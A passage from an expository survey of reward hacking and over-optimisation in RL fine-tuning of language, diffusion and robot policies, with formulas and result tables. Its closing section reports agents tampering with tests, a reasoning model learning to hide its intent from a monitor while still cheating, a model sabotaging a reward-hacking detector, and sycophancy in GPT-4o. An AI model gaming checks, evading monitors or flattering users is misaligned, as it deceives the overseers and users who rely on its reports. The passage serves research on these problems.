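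Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't rule out reward hacking, because these sets still include all small adjustments to some of their members. On a finite set of policies, a proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies. That paper also proves that wrong transition rules are exploitable on the same large sets, but it finds no similar guarantee for finite sets.

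A language model's probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the result for finite sets does not apply to it. The theorem for large sets does not strictly apply either, because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts and cannot adjust every probability independently. But the same reasoning works for the weights. If the gradients of the two expected rewards point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

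This result shows only that hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless cases. If a policy that solved climate change had a low proxy reward for washing dishes, the proxy and true rewards would be hackable, but training would hardly ever reach that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a better one should distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and specify how far the true reward must fall to count as hacking.

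He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, take a more practical definition from that paper, under which a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base model. The definition suits fine-tuning because developers can always keep the base model.

### Recasting exploitation as hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every reversal caused by a wrong transition rule, some wrong reward causes the same reversal in the true environment. Suppose π is better than π′ in reality, but the planner's model reverses them. Let F(π) be the list of how often π takes each action in each state in the true environment, with later steps discounted. The return is then the sum of the rewards weighted by F(π). Now choose the proxy reward

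R′ = F(π′) − F(π).

Under this proxy, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared entries of F(π′) − F(π). This sum is positive because the two policies have different true returns, so F(π′) and F(π) must differ. Since π is still better under the true reward, R and R′ are hackable.

The converse is false, because some reward errors have effects that no mistake about transitions could have. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every press of a left button, and the proxy reward is 1 for every press of a right button. The proxy reverses the ranking of "always left" and "always right". A mistake about transitions would leave the ranking unchanged, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses and not on where the press leads.

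Knowing the transitions exactly therefore removes one cause of error, but it does not limit which pairs of policies a planner may rank wrongly. It also removes a warning sign, because a robot that follows a bad plan soon observes something its model did not predict and can correct the model. A language model's text always comes out as planned, so a developer learns of a mistake in the reward only from someone or something that judges the text independently of that reward.

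### Whether better planning means more hacking

The tilted distribution is what a perfect planner would produce, so we can use it to test exactly whether a better planner always does more reward hacking when only the reward can be wrong. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs are exploits, with a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 0. All other outputs have a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. Tilting multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(0.5/β).

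| | Share of exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1.005 | 0.99 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 3% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 60% | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | over 99% | 1.50 | under 0.01 |

On the base model's outputs, the proxy is wrong by only 0.015 on average. This average is a poor predictor of the proxy's error after optimisation, because optimisation makes the rare outputs with large errors common.

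The table supports the argument only when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.5, even a perfect planner produces few exploits, and a crude optimiser with no penalty could produce many more. A developer who plans well can also choose a larger β.

The kind of error matters too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, outputs whose proxy reward is x above average have a true reward that is above average by

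x · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of any apparent improvement is real. Better planning then never lowers the true reward, but it raises it by less than it raises the proxy. The true reward can fall only if the errors have a different pattern, such as when a few poor outputs get very high scores.

Real optimisers never reach the exact optimum, because they can reinforce only what they sample. This offers little protection when 1% of outputs are exploits. About 8% of GRPO groups of eight then contain an exploit, and in this example only these groups change the policy. Best-of-100 sampling returns an exploit 63% of the time without any training. But if only one output in a million is an exploit, 100,000 samples have about a 10% chance of containing one. Poor search then protects the true reward, since about 95% of outputs from the exact optimum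 at β = 0.03 would still be exploits.

This protection is weaker for methods that differentiate the reward, because they don't have to sample an exploit to move towards it. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels whose values vary independently, and the proxy rises if each pixel shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation in a particular direction. Random variation mostly cancels across pixels, so the combined shift is ten standard deviations from the average, and sampling would practically never produce it. But a single gradient gives the direction to move every pixel. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would subtract 5 points from the reward for this shift, but DRaFT and AlignProp have no such penalty.

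Score-function methods can also reach rare exploits if the proxy reward rises gradually on the way to them, just as partial credit helps these methods reach rare solutions. Poor coverage therefore reliably protects only against exploits that are both rare and isolated.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the large model.

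In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gain in true reward followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling

d · (a − b · log d) for PPO,

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and has disappeared at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

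The exploit example produces the same pattern if the base model also has room to improve its true reward. Suppose 50% of its outputs are poor, with true and proxy rewards of 0, 49% are good, with true and proxy rewards of 1, and 1% are exploits as before. At the optimum, the true reward rises from 0.49 for the base model to 0.88 at β = 0.33, because good outputs replace poor ones. It then falls to 0.25 at β = 0.1 and almost to 0 at β = 0.05, as exploits replace good outputs. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.51 to 1.50.

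In the experiments, larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same.

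Other studies disagree about the effect of capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one finding that more capable agents often exploit a misspecified reward, and another that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimises less than one with 1 billion when developers train directly on comparisons.

Best-of-n sampling and PPO search very differently. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same KL divergence, PPO had both optimised and over-optimised less than best-of-n. At the same proxy reward, the two methods had much more similar true rewards, although PPO's peaked somewhat higher. The proxy reward is therefore a better basis than KL divergence for comparing how much different methods hack.

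DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise. When quality was measured by GPT-4's judgements, the PPO formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting the objective for response length, a feature that models often exploit, did not solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

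Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They derived a new law from information theory that explains 97–99% of the variation in their results. It holds for best-of-n sampling and tilted policies.

The experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues each use a neural network as the "true" reward. The proxies were trained on that network's labels, so they may share mistakes with it that human judges would notice.

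### Loss of variety in diffusion models

In image models, the most visible side effect is often a loss of variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) used DRaFT to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore, a reward trained on human preferences. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the base model varied the pose and background across six images. The fine-tuned model produced almost the same picture each time, always with a high score.

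Jena and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the optimum for image models is the same distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues described for text. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking and argue that the reward is not at fault.

Whether this is hacking depends on what the designers want. If they want a single excellent image, the optimum is correct. If they also want variety, no reward that scores images one at a time can fully capture what they want, because variety is a property of a set of images. Even a reward model that perfectly predicts human ratings of individual images is then only a proxy.

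Jena and colleagues tested a KL penalty as a remedy and found it hard to tune. Stable Diffusion XL produced high-quality images with a penalty coefficient of 10, but the older version 1.4 failed at that value and worked best at 0.1. Each setting required a new training run of 32 GPU hours. Scaling down the trained weights after fine-tuning needs no new run, but like the KL penalty, it affects every denoising step equally.

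Their own method, *annealed importance guidance*, mostly follows the base model in the early sampling steps, which set the content, and then shifts gradually towards the fine-tuned model. Human judges found the results more varied and of higher quality than DRaFT's.

### Gradient and sampling methods at equal reward

If reward gradients lead to worse exploits, a gradient method should produce worse images than a score-function method when both reach the same proxy reward. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared images from AlignProp, a gradient method, and DDPO, a score-function method, all with an aesthetic score of about 7. Both sets showed the same signs of over-optimisation, with repetitive styles, backgrounds and sunlight.

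Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe RL methods as less prone to over-optimisation than gradient methods, but as needing more samples. They measured over-optimisation by training on one reward and tracking a different one. Increasing DDPO's updates from 2 to 100 per round made it learn faster but worsened over-optimisation. AlignProp and DDPO also differ in their updates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reward gradients.

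Their own method, TDPO, is a score-function method that estimates a reward for each denoising step. In their tests, it generalised better to other rewards than DDPO and AlignProp. It did much worse in a later comparison, *Explore or Converge?* (2026), by Yan, Peng and colleagues. They trained seven methods until their aesthetic scores were close to 6, then measured twelve other qualities. None of the seven used reward gradients. For four of them, the table shows how far the images are from a reference set, how varied they are, and how well they match the prompt.

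| Method | Aesthetic score | Distance from reference images (lower is better) | Variety | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.51 | – | 0.646 | 0.243 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95.2 | 0.601 | 0.239 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 63.3 | 0.643 | 0.242 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 0.232 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 49.4 | 0.653 | 0.244 |

TDPO had the worst result on eight of the twelve measures. SGPO, developed by Yan and colleagues, was in the top two on all twelve. It rewards early steps for moving away from pure noise and middle steps for the aesthetic score, and it keeps the late steps close to the base model's image. The methods differed greatly on these measures at nearly equal aesthetic scores, so the damage depends on more than the proxy reward. Because two methods that both use sampling can differ greatly, these results don't settle whether reward gradients make hacking worse.

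### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. In the PPO experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked like *early stopping*, which means ending training before the true reward falls. At the same distance from the starting model, runs with the penalty had higher proxy rewards than runs without it, but the same true rewards. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

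Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report a similar result for images. The penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays hacking. They describe the hacking in the images but do not measure it.

The exploit example shows when to expect this. If all other outputs score 1, exploits are the only way to raise the average proxy reward. An average of 1.3 then requires 60% exploits, whatever the training method. But if the base model also produces poor outputs, different mixtures can have the same average. For example, an average of 1 could come entirely from good outputs, or from two-thirds exploits and one-third poor outputs. A penalty can then affect which mixture training reaches.

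Some results suggest that the penalty does more than slow training. Yan and colleagues found that DPOK, which has a KL penalty, did better than DDPO on eleven of twelve measures. Its aesthetic score was slightly lower, however, and the two methods differ in other ways. The penalty also partly explains why Adjoint Matching produces more variety than DRaFT.

Early stopping needs a measure other than the proxy, because the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. Developers often inspect the outputs, which Zhang and colleagues consider impractical on a large scale. Developers can also track rewards they are not training on, as Zhang and colleagues do. Either way, they have to check often, because the true reward can rise with the proxy for a time and then suddenly collapse, as it did in experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite.

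### Better rewards

Collecting new human judgements during training corrects mistakes in the reward model that the optimiser has begun to exploit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on these judgements slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Another approach is to train on several rewards at once, so that an exploit has to score well on all of them. In the exploit example, adding a second reward of 1 for ordinary outputs and 0 for exploits gives ordinary outputs a total of 2 and exploits only 1.5. Liang and colleagues saw this effect in an image model. When trained only on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are present, the model soon left out backgrounds. Adding a human-preference reward restored richer scenes and delayed the hacking. The shortcuts could still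 return with long enough training, so they still recommend early stopping.

Training on several rewards also slows progress on each. Their method scored 0.98 on GenEval when it trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone, and 0.92 when it trained the model on three equally weighted rewards. GRPO's score fell from 0.96 to 0.77.

Developers can also make a reward more conservative by subtracting a margin of error from it. Suppose the margin is 0.6 for exploits and 0.05 for other outputs. The reward then falls to 0.9 for exploits and 0.95 for other outputs, and the share of exploits at β = 0.1 drops from 60% to 0.6%. SEIKO adds the margin instead, because new measurements will correct its estimates. Subtracting it is safer when no more measurements will follow.

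A conservative reward helps only if the estimated margin is large where the proxy is wrong. One way to estimate the margin is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, according to the title of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that Yan and colleagues cite.

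GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, uses disagreement between rewards to decide which images to penalise. It ranks each batch of images by the proxy and by two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 40% on average on the other two is suspicious. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the largest gaps between these rankings, so the model can move away from the base model freely on most images. It also gives more credit to good images that differ from the others in their group.

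The following table compares GARDO with GRPO on two training tasks, one with GenEval as the proxy and the other with the accuracy of text in the image. Quality is the score from HPSv3, a human-preference model that neither method used in training. The GRPO versions shown here do not divide advantages by the standard deviation, a change that slightly reduced hacking by itself.

| | GenEval: proxy | GenEval: quality | GenEval: variety | Text: proxy | Text: quality | Text: variety |
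|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO reached the proxy rewards of unpenalised GRPO with much less damage. But its quality score on GenEval was still below the base model's, and on the text task the score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 when training continued from 600 to 1,400 steps. He et al. also report good results on an aesthetic score and ImageReward, but these are not independent tests because GARDO uses the same two models to identify suspicious images.

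GARDO also replaces the reference model in the penalty with the current policy from time to time. If an ordinary KL penalty applied to every output, these replacements would gradually remove its protection. Reaching the optimum, making it the new reference and optimising again multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, which has the same effect as halving β. In the exploit example, a second round at β = 0.1 would raise the share of exploits from 60% to over 99%. GARDO therefore depends heavily on penalising the right images.

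Moving the reference lets training go further beyond the base model. He et al. trained models to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO 9% with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 and 28% without one, and GARDO 38%.

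## Tools, users and robots: when the transitions are no longer known

A coding assistant may write a command, wait for a computer to run it, and read the output before continuing. The assistant still appends its own tokens to the text, but the output comes from outside, and the optimiser usually cannot compute it from the text alone. The same is true of search results, web pages and a user's replies. Developers call a model that works this way an *agent*.

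Let aₜ be everything the agent writes in turn t, oₜ the reply from outside, and hₜ the text so far. The probability of an episode is

π(a₁ | h₁) · p(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · p(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

The unknown transition probabilities p still drop out of the score-function gradient, so PPO and GRPO also work for agents, as long as the training code uses only the log-probabilities of the agent's own tokens. Methods that need to compute or restore the next state are harder to apply.

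### Values and plans when replies are uncertain

For closed text generation, averaging exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations gives the exact soft value. When some replies come from outside the model, this average treats lucky replies as if the agent could choose them, as in the lottery example. Suppose a search returns a useful page 30% of the time, a useful page earns 1, any other page earns 0, and β is 0.1. In the tilted distribution over whole transcripts, more than 99.9% of searches return a useful page. No policy can match this distribution, because fine-tuning the agent does not change the search engine.

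The correct value alternates soft maxima over actions with plain averages over replies, so estimating it requires sampling several replies to each action and several further actions after each reply. Taking ten samples at each step of an exchange with five actions and five replies requires 10¹⁰ episodes. Developers therefore often return to bootstrapping, despite its instability. AgentPRM, one of the methods in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, trains a value network this way for tool use and web navigation, because rerunning the environment from every step would take too many resources. The AgentPRM paper reports eight times better sample efficiency than with sampled continuations.

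The case for treating fine-tuning as Bayesian inference is also weaker when the model receives replies from outside. A reader of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the blog version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, asked whether its conclusions hold for a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person during fine-tuning. Korbak replied that such a policy is a collection of distributions, one for each state. Each may collapse to a single best action, which is arguably what RL should produce. On this view, whether the Bayesian account fits depends largely on whether developers want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. If they want a decision-maker, staying close to the base model may be useful only as a means to another end, such as protecting against a faulty reward.

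The contextual-bandit description also fails. Suppose a file is in one of ten folders and a search command shows which. An answer written in advance names the right folder 10% of the time, while an agent that reads the search result before answering is always right. Describing this task as a single choice would require an action that is a complete plan for every possible reply. With ten possible replies in each of five turns, that plan would cover 100,000 sequences of replies. Turn-PPO, another method in the survey, treats each turn as one action instead. The Turn-PPO paper reports more stable training than with ordinary PPO on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle.

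The search command earns no reward itself, but the agent needs it to learn a fact that it could not compute from the text. Agents therefore have to explore their surroundings as well as search for good outputs. This complicates credit assignment, because an action that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best one given what the agent knew. Zhang observes that most current methods judge actions by their outcomes and do not distinguish poor decisions from missing information.

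### Restarts and hidden state

Returning an agent to an earlier point in its text does not undo its changes to a database, and a website may have changed in the meantime. An exact restart also requires restoring the environment, including the parts that never appeared in the text. Nobody can restore a human user to their state before the conversation.

Zhang gives a short proof that, without such restarts, a record of texts, actions and rewards may not show whether an action helped or hurt. An example with the same structure is a shopping site that runs on two servers. Each handles half the visits, and the agent's text does not show which one it is using. In the record, every visit to server 1 used the search box, every visit to server 2 used the menu, and all of them succeeded. If the search box works on both servers and the menu fails on server 1, searching raises the success rate by 50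 percentage points. If the menu works on both and the search box fails on server 2, searching lowers it by 50 points. Both cases produce the same record, so collecting more of it would not help. Restoring the same server state and trying both actions would show which case is true.

When developers cannot restore the state, some have a language model read the finished transcript and estimate what would have happened after a different action. Such estimates may be useful for training, but Zhang classes them as the model's guesses unless someone has checked them against real restarts. SWEET-RL uses hidden information differently, giving its value network the correct answer and the rest of the episode during training, while the agent receives only what it would have in use.

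Agent tasks are also much longer. According to the survey, fixing a software fault takes 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 20 to 100 turns or more. Its figure of a hundredfold loss in signal-to-noise ratio over 100 turns is only a rough guide because, according to the same survey, the variance also depends on factors other than length.

### A robot controlled by a diffusion policy

For some robots, every decision involves both known and unknown transitions. A *diffusion policy* is a diffusion model that produces movements instead of images. It takes an observation from the robot, such as a camera image, and denoises random numbers into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the movements, and the process repeats with a new observation. Developers usually train these policies to imitate human demonstrations and then improve them with RL.

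*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) combines denoising steps and robot actions in one decision process. The state contains the observation and the partly denoised action chunk. At every denoising step but the last, the observation stays the same and the chunk becomes less noisy. After the last step, the robot carries out the chunk, physics determines the next observation, and the program draws fresh noise for the next chunk. If an episode has 50 chunks and each takes 10 denoising steps, the process contains 500 decisions, and the robot moves after only 50 of them.

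DPPO applies PPO to this longer process. It computes an advantage for each chunk by comparing the return with a value estimate based only on the observation. All the chunk's denoising steps share this advantage, with less weight on the noisier steps.

Ren and colleagues used DPPO to train a diffusion policy in simulation to attach a leg to a tabletop. Without further training, the policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on a real robot. A simpler policy, which added normally distributed noise to a single predicted action, succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but failed every real trial, apparently because its movements were jerky. When it was also trained to stay close to the demonstrations, it succeeded 53% of the time in simulation and 50% in reality. The simulator was a known model for both policies, but without that extra training the simpler one learned movements that worked only there.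 Ren and colleagues suggest that denoising keeps exploration close to the demonstrated movements, which may explain why the DPPO policy transferred better.

The table shows which tools are available at each level.

| | Denoising steps | Physical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transition rule | Known | Unknown on a real robot |
| Restarts | From any partly denoised action | Only in a simulator |
| Gradients | Score-function or pathwise | Score-function, or pathwise through a learned model |
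| Value estimates | From sampled continuations, given a value for the finished action | Learned from experience |

A learned estimate of the finished action's value, Q(s, a), connects the two levels. With Q as the reward, denoising a single action chunk becomes the same planning problem as fine-tuning an image model. Q is a proxy reward, so the optimiser can exploit errors in Q. Ren and colleagues think this helps explain why several methods that follow the gradient of Q were unstable on hard tasks.

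*DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Q to assign credit within the denoising process. It trains a second network to predict the value of the final action from a partly denoised one. The credit for a denoising step is the change in this prediction, much as VinePPO measures the change in expected reward across a reasoning step. *DIA* adds this credit to the ordinary advantage for the whole chunk.

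| Simulated task | DPPO | DIA |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an object with two arms: success | 90% | 91% |
| The same task: average return | 356 | 439 |
| Assembling a lamp: success | 35% | 47% |
| Four kitchen tasks, never demonstrated together: all completed | 0% | 69% |

On the two-arm task, the return was higher at nearly the same success rate because the policy finished faster. The kitchen result is more striking because the policy had to combine pieces from separate demonstrations. All the experiments were in simulation.

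Separating the denoising steps from the physical steps matters. When Sohal and colleagues calculated advantages along a single chain of denoising and physical steps, the training reward on the two-arm task was 235, compared with 318 for DPPO and 375 for DIA. In the single chain, the value estimate for a partly denoised action also had to account for the effects of random noise in all later actions. Ren and colleagues had similarly found that training worked better when their value estimate ignored the denoised action.

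Pathwise gradients can also be useful for the denoising steps, whose transitions are known. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) treats the random draws as part of the observation, which makes it possible to differentiate through denoising. It still uses a policy gradient for the physical steps, because the derivatives of real-world dynamics aren't available. DSRL instead leaves the pretrained denoiser unchanged. It trains a small policy to choose the starting noise, so the whole denoiser becomes part of the environment, as *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) explains.

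The idea of coverage also applies to robots. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) measured pass@k by resetting a simulator to the same starting position and running the policy k times. During imitation training, pass@k for large k peaked early and then declined while average success was still improving. Starting RL from an earlier checkpoint with similar average success but better pass@k led to better final results. Measuring pass@k would be impractical on real robots, so Sun and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by how closely its sampled actions match held-out demonstrations.

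### Sandboxes and simulated users

Developers can recover some of the lost advantages by placing the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer system that they control, with its own files, programs and databases. If the sandbox stores its complete state, a program can copy it, run a different action in each copy, and compare the results. *EnvACE* (2026) notes that such environments give real responses to an agent's actions but are expensive to build in large numbers.

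Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use parallel copies to improve agents without changing their weights. Their method, AMC, runs 15 attempts at the same task. At certain points, a value network scores each attempt, and the program randomly selects which to continue, favouring those with high scores. It drops some attempts and duplicates others. If the reward comes only at the end, an attempt's weight changes between selections by a factor of

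exp( (V*(new state) − V*(old state)) / β ).

At β = 0.1, a rise in value from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the weight by about 7.4. With exact values and enough attempts, the result approaches the tilted distribution over episodes. The method doesn't need access to the agent's parameters, so it also works with commercial models.

| Environment and agent | One attempt | Best of 15 | AMC with 15 attempts |
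|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Crafting game, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Crafting game, GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from choosing the best of 15, and AMC usually improves the result further. In the last row AMC made the result worse, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the value network dropping promising attempts. With the same small Qwen model on the science tasks, AMC outperformed GRPO training once it had 25 attempts per task.

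AMC's target includes lucky replies, because its derivation treats the environment's transitions as part of the policy. This is reasonable when a program can run many copies and keep one, since the luck in the chosen copy has already occurred, but an agent that sends a real payment has only one attempt. In practice, AMC also trains its value network to predict the average future reward instead of the soft value. Hwang and colleagues accept this simplification because the average is easier to train on and works about as well.

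For conversations, a second language model can simulate the user. Developers can restart this simulated user at any point and sample as many replies as they want. Its replies are random, but a program can compute their probabilities, as with the dice in backgammon. However, developers don't know how well it represents real people. An agent trained on it may learn phrases that satisfy the simulated user but irritate real ones, which would be model exploitation.

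### Learned world models

A *world model* is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that agents have done best where interaction takes few resources, as in games, mathematics and programming, and that world models could extend this success to robots and scientific experiments. Once trained, a world model is a known transition rule, but for an imitation of the environment rather than the environment itself.

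For software agents, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates thousands of digital environments. Agents trained in environments that were new to the simulator improved by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks. Deliberately adding difficulties that real environments rarely produce led to gains of 12.3 and 16.3 points on two others. However, the simulator's accuracy and the agents' gains decline without a detailed description of the starting state. This is again the problem of hidden state, because the simulator has to make up any database contents missing from its input.

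World models can also train an agent to anticipate what its actions will do. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the agent first practises predicting the next state and then learns the task by RL. This did better than RL alone on household tasks in a text game and on customer-service conversations.

In robotics, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies inside several world models. All of them did better than supervised policies, but not as well as policies trained in the original simulator. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, two policies trained in world models completed 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the supervised policy.

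A planner can reduce model exploitation by avoiding actions whose results are uncertain. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) differentiates through a learned world model to improve a few action sequences proposed by a policy, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement among several value networks. Using gradients reduces the number of world-model evaluations per step to 15, from 9,216 for the sampling-based planner it replaced.

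Alternatively, developers can repair the world model. More data from the real environment would help, but collecting it may be slow or dangerous. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people which of two simulated episodes looks more realistic. They use the same formula for comparisons as a reward model does, but put the episode's log-probability under the world model in place of its reward:

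P(episode 1 judged more realistic) = σ( log T̂(episode 1) − log T̂(episode 2) ).

Here log T̂ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the episode's transitions. The wording of the question can change which episode a rater chooses. Suppose that in one episode a simulated robot reaches the exit of a maze by passing through a wall. A rater asked which episode is better may choose that episode because it is faster, while a rater asked which is more realistic will reject it.

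Comparisons contain little information about transitions. A world model needed about a million comparisons of randomly chosen episodes to become as accurate as one trained on 1,000 real transitions. *RENEW* therefore starts its simulated episodes in states where several copies of the world model make different predictions. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correct predictions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while random selection raised it to 93.2%. If errors were spread evenly and independently, the chance of predicting 20 steps correctly would rise from about 7% to 57%. A planner that searches for errors would encounter them more often. A program with access to the true rules made all the comparisons, so the experiments do not show how well human raters would do.

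### Reward tampering

Access to the outside world also changes what an agent can do to its reward. Suppose an agent produces some work w, a checking program c scores it, and the recorded reward is c(w). A closed text generator can affect only w, so if it receives a high reward for a bad answer, the error is in c and a better checker would fix it. An agent that can edit files may also be able to change c, for example by rewriting the tests its code must pass.

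*Reward tampering* means raising the recorded reward by altering the process that computes it. An agent tampers with the reward if it changes the expected answers in a set of tests. If it instead writes a program that returns the expected answers for known test cases, it has changed only w, which is ordinary reward hacking. Even a perfect checker gives no protection if the agent can replace it, so developers have to keep the scoring process out of the agent's reach or score the work again with an untouched copy.

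A KL penalty alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and tampers with the tests in another 1%, and both earn a recorded reward of 1. Tilting multiplies the two probabilities by the same factor, so a third of the recorded successes still come from tampering, whatever the value of β. The proportion could grow over a training run, because each task needs its own honest solution, while a single form of tampering may work on many tasks.

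*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a reasoning model learned during training to make programming tests pass without a working solution, and that this behaviour became widespread. A second model that read the first model's reasoning caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. When training also penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged as suspicious, the model learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat. The penalty had made the monitor part of the reward, and training then exploited the monitor's mistakes.

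In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it earns rewards this way. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment does not show how often models discover reward hacking unaided.

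When people provide the reward, it depends partly on what they believe and want. A person may rate a single flattering answer too highly. Over a long conversation, an agent's earlier messages can also change the person's beliefs or wants, and so how they rate later messages. The rater is then part of the environment, and nobody can compute the rater's transitions or reset the rater to an earlier state.

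In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been holding the tendency in check. It does not establish whether the model changed its users' judgement or only appealed to a liking for agreement they already had. Ratings from the same users could hardly distinguish the two, so developers would need judgements from people who had not taken part in the conversations.
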